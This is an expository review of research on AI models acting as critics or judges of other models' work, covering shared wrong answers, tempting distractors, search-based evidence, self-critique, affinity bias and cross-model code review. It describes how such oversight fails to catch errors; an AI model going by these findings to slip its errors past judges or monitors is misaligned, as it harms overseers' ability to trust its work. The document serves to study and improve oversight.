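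When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

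Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement on shared errors depended on the models' characteristics. Having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. They also estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on 13.5 points more of their shared errors on Helm than two average models do, and on 5 points more on Hugging Face. Choosing a strong critic from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will differ from the author's.

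The share of the author's errors that a critic would pass depends on both the 60% figure and how often the critic fails on the questions the author got wrong, since a critic that solves a question correctly will reject the wrong answer. If the critic fails on half of those questions and gives the same wrong answer as the author in 60% of those failures, it passes 30% of the author's errors. Strong models make fewer errors, so they may still be better critics even though their remaining errors are more alike.

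To see the effect on grading, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because some of their wrong answers matched the judge's. They were too low for more accurate models, which lost credit for correct answers when the judge's were wrong.

### Tempting answers and faulty answer keys

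Models can choose the same wrong answer without having learned the same falsehood, because some wrong options seem more plausible than others. The 33% agreement rate for random choice assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. This is seldom true, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than that.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. The paper calls these errors shared misconceptions, but adds that an attractive wrong option often causes them.

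Teachers have the same difficulty when they interpret exam results. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) warns that students' wrong answers can cluster on one option because of a misconception, but also because the option is unusually attractive, a second option is also correct, or the answer key is wrong. The last two causes matter for Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy, because the more a model knows, the larger the share of its remaining "errors" that could come from questions with two correct answers or a wrong key. Strong models could therefore agree more often even if they are no more alike.

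Wrong reference answers don't seem to explain most shared errors, at least in one kind of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models and flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing the questions with flagged answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. In the same study, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when the same model gave both, and 0.37 to 0.60 when different models did. Asking a different model therefore gives a more independent answer than asking the same one again, but not a fully independent one.

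Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected directly for tempting options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. A tempting option raises both this expected rate and the pair's observed rate, so the difference between the two should be specific to the pair. The difference was larger for pairs whose answers to unrelated prompts were similar in structure. This association was modest but appeared in all ten sets of benchmarks, so tempting options can't fully explain why models give the same wrong answers.

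However, the correction can't distinguish a tempting wrong option from a falsehood that nearly all models have learned, because the other 36 models will repeat the falsehood too. It can still show that some pairs of models share more errors than others.

A critic that makes the same mistake as the author will approve it, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A critic trained on different data may not share the author's misconception, but it may well choose the same tempting wrong option. Evidence that establishes the correct answer could help with both kinds of mistake.

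### Giving the critic outside evidence

In *SAGE*, judges could search the web in several rounds before giving a verdict. When GPT-3.5 judged its own answers, search made it agree more often with a grader that had the reference answers. Agreement rose from 67% to 80% on ambiguous questions, and from 51% to 79% on questions whose answers change over time. Experiments from 2026 with newer models also found that search helps.

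In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let judges decline to give a verdict when uncertain, and set the threshold for declining so that at most 20% of the verdicts given should be wrong. Under this rule, Qwen3-8B could give a verdict on only 7% of its own answers to questions from the Natural Questions collection. When it could search the web in uncertain cases, it gave a verdict on 82%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, web search raised the share from 5% to 74%.

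This is a large improvement for a critic whose weights stayed the same, but a 20% error rate is high. With the error rate limited to 10%, Qwen3-8B could judge only 2% of its answers on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA, even with search. Search results also made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

Search helps less if no single page contains the answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 755 questions about solar cells in six ways, five of which used retrieved text or a database. Many questions required a count, a median or a trend across the scientific literature. The researchers computed the correct answers from 45,441 measurements. Only 20.4% of the model's answers were right. Qwen3-14B and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged all the answers without being told which system had produced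 them. The last column below applies the acceptance formula for retry loops to the published rates.

| Critic | Extra material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved passages and database queries | 30.1% | 40.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 67% |
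| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages and database queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | Over 99% |

Without extra material, Qwen3-14B's approval of its own answers was weak evidence that they were correct. It was right on 25% of the answers it accepted, compared with 20.4% of all its answers. Giving it retrieved passages helped somewhat, but a critic can't check a median over hundreds of papers with at most eight passages. Giving it the correct answer helped far more, but a developer who had that answer would have little need for a critic. Even with the correct answer, Qwen3-14B accepted a tenth of the wrong answers, so missing knowledge was not its only problem.

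A record of how the author got its answer can also help the critic judge it. One of the six systems queried a database of measurements. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. From the queries, it could notice, for instance, that the author had computed an average instead of a median. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate fell from 53.9% to 26.8%.

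*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) concludes that what a judge sees matters more than which model it is. The study tested three judges, the most expensive at least ten times the price of the cheapest, on 1,100 claims, some supported by a document and some not. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

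Han and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 without any extra material was a much better critic than Qwen3-14B with it. This apparent counterexample is probably due to the task. The passages retrieved for the solar cell questions often lacked the answer, so more depended on the critic's own ability. Kumar and colleagues counted a claim as bad if the document didn't support it, so even a capable judge could hardly know without seeing the document. A stronger model can make up for some missing evidence, but it can't reliably guess what an unseen document contains.

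On factual questions with a single right answer, Kumar and colleagues' judge scored 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a relevant text, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Irrelevant evidence can make a judge less accurate than no evidence. In another test, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with the source for a different question.

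A critic that makes false complaints can be worse than no critic. When a model revised its factual answers in response to a judge that lacked the relevant text, the answers got worse. On a test of following instructions, feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

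Running code can supply missing knowledge, as in the one-day test that exposes the faulty sales function. But if the critic doesn't know that the report should include the last day, it may accept a total of zero as correct.

Tests also have to include the case that the code gets wrong. In Gozel's task, the program had to merge ranges of numbers that touch, but the faulty version also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. It passed every test in the loop because none of them included such a case. A separate set of tests with randomly generated ranges revealed the error. A model that writes its own tests may leave out the same case it overlooked when it wrote the code.

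## Reasoning patterns that the author and the critic share

A critic can have every fact it needs and still approve a wrong answer because it reasons the way the author did. Suppose a straight fence is 30 metres long and has a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. An author asked for the number of posts divides 30 by 3 and answers 10. The correct answer is 11, because ten gaps need eleven posts. A critic that checks by dividing 30 by 3 also gets 10 and accepts the answer.

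Both models have the facts they need to avoid the fence error. If asked how many posts a 3-metre fence has with one at each end, both would presumably answer "two", although dividing the length by the 3-metre spacing gives one. A critic could therefore find the error by drawing a short fence and counting the posts, whereas no amount of reasoning would reveal who sings the theme song of *Half & Half* to a model that doesn't know.

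### Solving the problem a second time

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both authors and critics and found that critics tended to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of the reviews that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the critic's own solution.

A model that solves a problem a second time often repeats its first mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, models that had given a wrong answer to a question about a medical image answered it again in a fresh session, without seeing their first answer. In 79.0% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Hiding the answer from a critic keeps it from influencing the critic, but the critic can still reach the same wrong answer on its own.

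These models may have lacked medical knowledge, so a follow-up test on the same questions is more informative. When the second solution disagreed with an answer the model had accepted, the researchers had the model identify the smallest visible difference between the two answers. A fresh session of the same model then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The same model could evidently recognise some of its errors when given a narrower question. But the check did not run when the second solution repeated the first mistake.

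Text models can be just as repetitive. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 198 graduate-level science questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. A ninth attempt would probably have confirmed the error. In another set-up, Sonnet had to defend its answer claim by claim against challenges from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku withheld approval on eight of the 12 questions, but also on 27 of the 130 that Sonnet had consistently answered correctly.

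Sedoc and colleagues argue that a critic needs independent knowledge to catch a false fact, but can catch a faulty step without expert knowledge by asking how it follows from the previous one. As evidence, they report that with GPT-5.4 as author and GPT-5.4-mini as critic, the chemistry answers that the critic accepted without revision were 46.2 percentage points more accurate than the rest, compared with 9.9 points in physics. They suggest that chemistry errors more often break a chain of reasoning.

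A simpler explanation fits the published percentages. GPT-5.4 got 36 of the 93 chemistry questions wrong but only four of the 86 physics questions, so the critic had few physics errors to catch. The critic accepted one of those four and none of the 36. But it also did not approve 42 of the 57 correct chemistry answers, so much of its success in chemistry came from approving few answers at all. The distinction between faulty steps and false facts is still useful, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

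### Critics from the same family and from other families

If models from the same family tend to reason alike, a critic should miss more errors made by models in its own family than by other models. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models, 21 chat or reasoning models and 16 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine task sets covered school and competition mathematics, general and specialist knowledge, sudokus, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must satisfy a set of conditions all at once.

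Each critic received the problem and the author's response, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The prompt described the response as a student's answer, so neither an authorship label nor placement in the assistant's turn could bias the critic toward its own work. The researchers compared three kinds of pairing across the 21 chat and reasoning models.

| Author of the answer | Wrong answers accepted, as the critic's own problem-solving improves | Verifier gain |
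|---|---|---|
| The critic itself | More | Smallest, and no larger for better solvers |
| Another model in the critic's family | More | Slightly larger for better solvers |
| A model from another family | Slightly fewer | Largest, especially for better solvers |

Verifier gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the author's own accuracy. It was close to zero when the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models checked themselves, and somewhat higher when the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves, though they became better at checking answers from other model families.

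Lu and colleagues conclude that critics favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. However, their comparison also changes the author's ability. When a better solver checks itself, the author is better too, whereas the authors from other families stay nearly the same. A better author leaves less room for improvement, so the stricter critic in the retry-loop example, which added 27.1 points for an author with 60% accuracy, would add only 7.6 for one with 90%.

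Stronger models also make errors that are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. They used only problems that every solution-writing model had got wrong at least once, so the difference did not arise simply because stronger models fail on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. More convincing errors could therefore explain part of the rise in false acceptances during self-critique.

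*Verification Mirage* avoids this problem by adjusting for how easily critics accepted each author's errors. After this adjustment, a critic's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A critic that would accept half of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. The study tested six small models on questions about medical images, but the result makes it unlikely that stronger authors explain the whole pattern.

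### Measuring how alike two models' solutions are

A family name is a crude measure of how similarly two models reason. The DeepSeek models in the experiment, for instance, are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning texts, yet a DeepSeek and a Qwen model counted as different families. Lu and colleagues therefore also compared the solutions themselves. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar content get similar lists. If $e_A(x)$ and $e_C(x)$ are the lists for the author's and the critic's solutions to problem $x$, the similarity over $N$ problems is

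$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{e_A(x)\cdot e_C(x)}{\lVert e_A(x)\rVert\,\lVert e_C(x)\rVert}$$

Each term is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. The researchers calculated similarity for 12 models, three from each of four families, which gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. In both groups, critics accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

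The embeddings may not capture the step that determines whether an answer is correct. "30 divided by 3 is 10, so there are 10 posts" and "30 divided by 3 is 10, plus one for the end, so there are 11 posts" are similar texts with different reasoning. Two solutions with the same mistake can look quite different if one is terse and the other rambles. The measure probably reflects style, length and layout as well as reasoning.

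A second measure was how predictable the author's text was to the critic, compared with how predictable it was to the other critics. When the text was more predictable to them, critics again accepted more wrong answers, and their gains were again smaller across families but very slightly larger within families. Predictability is also the usual measure of familiarity, so these results fit a preference for familiar wording as well as they fit shared reasoning.

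Ability could also produce the correlation. Strong models tend to write long, orderly solutions, so a strong critic's solutions will resemble a strong author's, and a strong author's errors are harder to spot. The 132 pairs reuse the same 12 models, so one unusual model affects many pairs. To establish the cause, researchers could have an author model reach the same wrong answer by several routes, keeping the style constant, and test whether critics accept a solution more often when it follows the route they would have taken.

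### Models that already check their work while solving

Lu and colleagues also propose an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Reasoning models may check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review by the same model to find. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained the least from self-critique.

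This explanation can also account for the false acceptances. If a model has already corrected the errors its checks can find, the remaining errors are the ones its checks miss. It would then accept a larger share of its wrong answers on review, even though it judged each answer as before.

The phrases don't show that the checks find errors, though. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including one Qwen3 model and one of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen. They found every point where a solution reached a possible final answer and compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the time, the further reasoning led to the same answer. For most models, it changed a wrong answer to the right one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy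 by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A gain of three points is still important for a model that is right 90% of the time, because it removes nearly a third of the errors. The models may also have corrected mistakes before reaching a first answer, which the study didn't count. But if late checks catch so few mistakes, they probably don't explain why a further review finds almost none. The model may well be repeating its earlier reasoning in both the late checks and the review.

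Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer. The longer solutions, which contained more checking, raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points more, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. A model that writes "wait" more often after such training may therefore have improved mostly because its first answers contain fewer mistakes.

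Researchers could test the two explanations by giving one reasoning model's wrong answers to several critics that solve problems equally well, including the author. If the remaining errors are simply hard to find, all the critics should miss about the same share. If the author repeats its own reasoning, it should miss more than the others. The results of *Verification Mirage* favour the second explanation, but they come from visual questions, where checking a solution for errors differs from rereading a calculation.

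Qwen3 allows another test because users can switch its reasoning mode off. If earlier checks have already caught the easy errors, verifier gain should be higher when the same critic reviews answers written with reasoning off. The author's accuracy would also change, so the comparison should use the false acceptance rate as well as verifier gain.

### Tasks that allow a different kind of check

A critic can check some answers without repeating the author's reasoning. To check a completed sudoku, it only needs to see whether any row, column or box contains a repeated digit. To check a 3SAT answer, it can put the proposed values into each clause. In both cases, errors in the author's reasoning don't affect the check.

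Lu and colleagues found larger gains on sudokus, 3SAT and both sets of mathematics problems than on common-sense, science and social science questions, where judging an answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. Self-critique added little on any task, but it also worked better on mathematics and logic. The competition mathematics results may be unreliable, because the researchers suspect that some models had seen similar problems in training.

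Matrix multiplication also produced small gains, although it requires no specialist knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a product offers no shortcut comparable to the one for a sudoku. There is a useful shortcut, however. If $C = AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The row sums of a correct answer must equal $A$ multiplied by the row sums of $B$. For the four-by-four matrices in the experiment, checking this takes 16 multiplications, compared with 64 for recomputing the whole product, and exposes any single wrong entry. Critics that recompute every entry instead can repeat the author's slips. The small gains suggest that the models rarely used such a check, though the study didn't test this. If they rarely did, telling the critic which method to use might help more than telling it to be careful.

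The task differences alone don't separate shared reasoning from the other explanations. A critic biased toward familiar text can also find errors in a sudoku, because a repeated digit is hard to overlook. But the differences do show why a result from one kind of task may not carry over to another. For example, a model that reviews sudokus well may be nearly useless for reviewing its own answers about biology.

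### Judges that agree with models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the answers that models choose, not by their texts. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Their measure, called CAPA, is

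$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 5.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.413. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 85% of questions have a $\kappa_p$ of only 0.20, because they would agree on 81.3% by chance. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of its final choice.

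Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. The models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge were measured on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%.

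The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and their similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Better models also tended to be more similar to the judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlations then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. The researchers call this preference for similar models affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves.

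A judge could produce this result without favoring any author. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it is using its own answers as the answer key, as Kim and colleagues did with another model's answers, and it gives too much credit to models that share its mistakes. Hiding the author or rewording the answer would do nothing to prevent this.

CAPA can't show whether two models share a faulty step or a false belief, since both lead to the same wrong option. Like the chance rates in Kim and colleagues' comparison, it also doesn't account for tempting wrong options. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

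The same measure also rose with capability across 130 models when the researchers compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

Agreement between what a model writes and how it reviews that writing isn't a sign of reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answer the changed question. More consistent models reproduced more of the physician-confirmed mistakes in a set of medical cases, even after controls for benchmark performance. Ten models are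 too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but a model that applies the same faulty rule when writing and reviewing would score well on consistency and approve its own error.

### Training a model to check its own answers

If poor self-critique comes partly from habits of reasoning, training should improve it without supplying missing facts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One copy received a reward for solving problems correctly. The other also solved problems but received a reward only for judging correctly whether its solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were correct and half were wrong, so it could not score well by approving everything.

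Learning to solve problems did not reliably make the models better at checking their own solutions. The researchers also had the models judge solutions by a DeepSeek model, with the following accuracy:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

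Training to check solutions helped the smallest model most. For the largest model, training to solve problems worked almost as well, so the two skills may be less separate in larger models. We can't tell from accuracy alone how the verdicts improved. If most of the DeepSeek model's solutions were correct, a critic could score higher just by becoming more lenient.

The models that learned to check also became better at solving problems. From the smallest model to the largest, they averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The 7B model needed about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

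Chen and colleagues tested whether the training had changed how the models reason by giving them partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to check solutions recovered from these mistakes and reached the right answer more often than the model trained to solve problems. As with other tests on planted errors, the improvement may be smaller for mistakes that the model makes itself.

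The researchers also tested the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers by adding them to a majority vote among many attempts. Before training, the verdicts changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four benchmarks. After the model was trained to check answers, its verdicts raised accuracy on three benchmarks and left it unchanged on the fourth. The largest increase, 3.4 points on a set of 30 competition problems, amounts to one more correct answer. All three models are small by current standards, and the training covered only mathematics, where a program could check which verdicts were right.

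## How much a separate critic removes

Only people who can change a model's weights can train a better critic. Others can still change the conversation in which the critic reads the work, which model acts as critic, or what evidence it can consult. Each change addresses different causes of a wrong approval.

| Change | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, same model | Effects of the conversation, such as the work standing in the model's own turn | Familiar wording, false beliefs and habits of reasoning |
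| Different model | Also some of the familiarity, and errors that the two models don't share | Errors that both models make |
| Tests, tools or source documents | Errors that the evidence contradicts | Errors that the critic doesn't think to check |

A different model nearly always starts in a new conversation, so measuring what it adds requires comparing it with the original model in a new conversation too.

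### A fresh session of the same model

Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own patches less generously in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether models also find more errors in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then inserted five errors into each. The same model reviewed each piece three times in the conversation that had produced it and three times in a fresh session that contained only the work. A program compared the reviews with the 150 planted errors.

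A review can miss errors or raise false alarms, and the F1 score combines both. Precision $P$ is the share of the critic's findings that match a planted error, and recall $R$ is the share of planted errors that the critic finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a review lists four problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. A critic that flags everything has high recall but low precision, so its F1 is low.

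In March 2026, Song reported that fresh sessions were clearly better. The statistical test behind this claim covered only the first of the three runs. The F1 scores for all three are:

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Original conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) |

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Song checked the records and excluded the third run in the original conversation. The script that wrote the result files already contained 92% of that run's findings word for word, so the model may not have produced them. Without that run, the average is 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original conversation. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). With the run included, the fresh session's advantage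 would still have been statistically significant.

The fresh sessions didn't find more of the planted errors. Their recall was 27.1%, compared with 28.3% in the original conversation. They scored slightly higher on F1 because they raised fewer other complaints. Some of those complaints may have been justified, because the scoring counts a real defect as a false alarm if nobody planted it.

The model did score significantly lower when it reviewed the work a second time in the original conversation than when it used a fresh session, with an F1 of only 21.7%. Song concludes that a second look helps only in a fresh session. However, the second request told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. If the model followed this instruction, it would leave out the planted errors it had already reported, which would lower the second review's score even if the two reviews together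 found more.

The experiment was also a weak test of conversation effects. The prompts Song specified put the work in a user message even when the review took place in the original conversation, and the errors in the work came from other sessions. The critic therefore never had to find an error in its own earlier turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the bias. The leftover conversation made little difference in this setup (28.6% versus 27.1%), but a fresh session could help more when the work is in the critic's own turn.

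Song also gave a fresh session the original request along with the work. That session scored 23.8%, lower than the fresh session without the request, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a critic can notice without knowing the request. The result therefore may not contradict the argument that a critic needs to know the requirements to catch errors like the missing last day in the sales function.

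### A second review by the same model or another

Song's October study also used three models from other developers as critics. In a single review where they received only the work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None differed significantly from the 28.6% of a fresh session of Claude, the model that had produced the work.

The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found partly different errors. In the first run, the fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. After the first Claude review, a second one found eight more errors, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. The 14-point difference between the two pairs is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 points.

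Claude and GPT-5.4 may have found more errors together because they have different blind spots, or because GPT-5.4 was the better critic. To separate these explanations, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The 4.1-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.184). About ten of the 14 points could therefore come from using a stronger critic, and it is unclear whether mixing models adds anything more.

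The overlap between reviews gives some evidence that different models have different blind spots. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52.2% when the reviews came from two fresh Claude sessions, 46.1% when they came from Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% when they came from Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Claude review in the original conversation and one in a fresh session shared 59.9%. Starting a new session doesn't seem to change which errors Claude notices, but changing the model does to some extent. The comparison is only suggestive, because two critics also overlap less if one finds far fewer errors.

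The type of work may matter too. On documents, every critic from another developer had a higher F1 than Claude did in any set-up. The best of them reached 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for the fresh Claude session. On code, the fresh Claude session scored highest, at 40.7%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and each category contains only ten pieces of work.

A different model has its own knowledge gaps. Song estimates that 9.4% of the other models' false alarms came from such gaps, mostly complaints that a feature or tool didn't exist when it did. A critic may reject correct work because the author used a recent tool that is missing from the critic's training data.

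All of these results come from one researcher's experiment with one author model. Nobody has checked by hand whether the program matched findings to errors correctly, and it counted an error as found whenever the line number matched. The Claude reviews exist only as transcriptions without the raw output, so even the runs that Song kept are unverified. The 56.7% is also the top of a range, since mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors depending on which runs are combined. Every mixed pair still found more than any Claude pair, which ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%.

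Song's check on outside data is less encouraging for mixed reviews. It used published verdicts on 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and the errors in them were the models' own. Pairing a review by the model that wrote the answer with one by Claude 3 Opus caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The models are old, and both of the writing model's reviews already took place outside the conversation. A small test on 12 articles was more favourable. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0% of the 43 errors that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had identified, and GPT-5.4 alone found 76.7%. But the pair's total combines six reviews of each article and GPT-5.4's only three, so the extra reviews could explain the difference.

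### Which model writes and which reviews

Song's critics only listed problems, whereas the critics in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced the final program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. Given the problem and a draft, the reviewer looked for bugs without running the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

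In all four pairings, including self-review, the critic received the draft in a new prompt without the earlier exchange. The experiment therefore compares models but doesn't show what happens when the critic stays in the conversation where the draft was written.

| Author | Critic | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
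| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failing drafts, so a fresh session of the same model can be a useful critic. However, some of these fixes may be retries that happened to succeed, as in Tsui's test on natural errors.

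GPT-5.5's drafts led to 104 working programs when Claude reviewed them and 98 when GPT-5.5 did, but this difference isn't statistically significant. Xiang and colleagues report no test of it, but their figures are enough to show this. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if Claude's review succeeded on every task where GPT-5.5's did, and on six more. Even then, the p-value would be 0.031, and the researchers' correction for their 15 comparisons would raise it to just over 0.05.

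Claude's drafts did significantly better after self-review than after review by GPT-5.5 (p = 0.032 after correction). On 12 tasks only the self-reviewed program worked, and on two tasks only the program reviewed by GPT-5.5 did. If independence from the author mattered most, GPT-5.5 should have been the better critic here.

A simpler explanation is that the two models differ in ability. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems by itself and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%, so Claude was the stronger programmer whether it was writing or reviewing. All the results fit the rule that a program turns out better if the stronger programmer has the last word, whether or not the two models share blind spots. Even after Claude reviewed them, GPT-5.5's drafts had a lower pass rate than Claude's own unreviewed drafts, and they cost about twice as much per task ($0.44 instead of $0.23).

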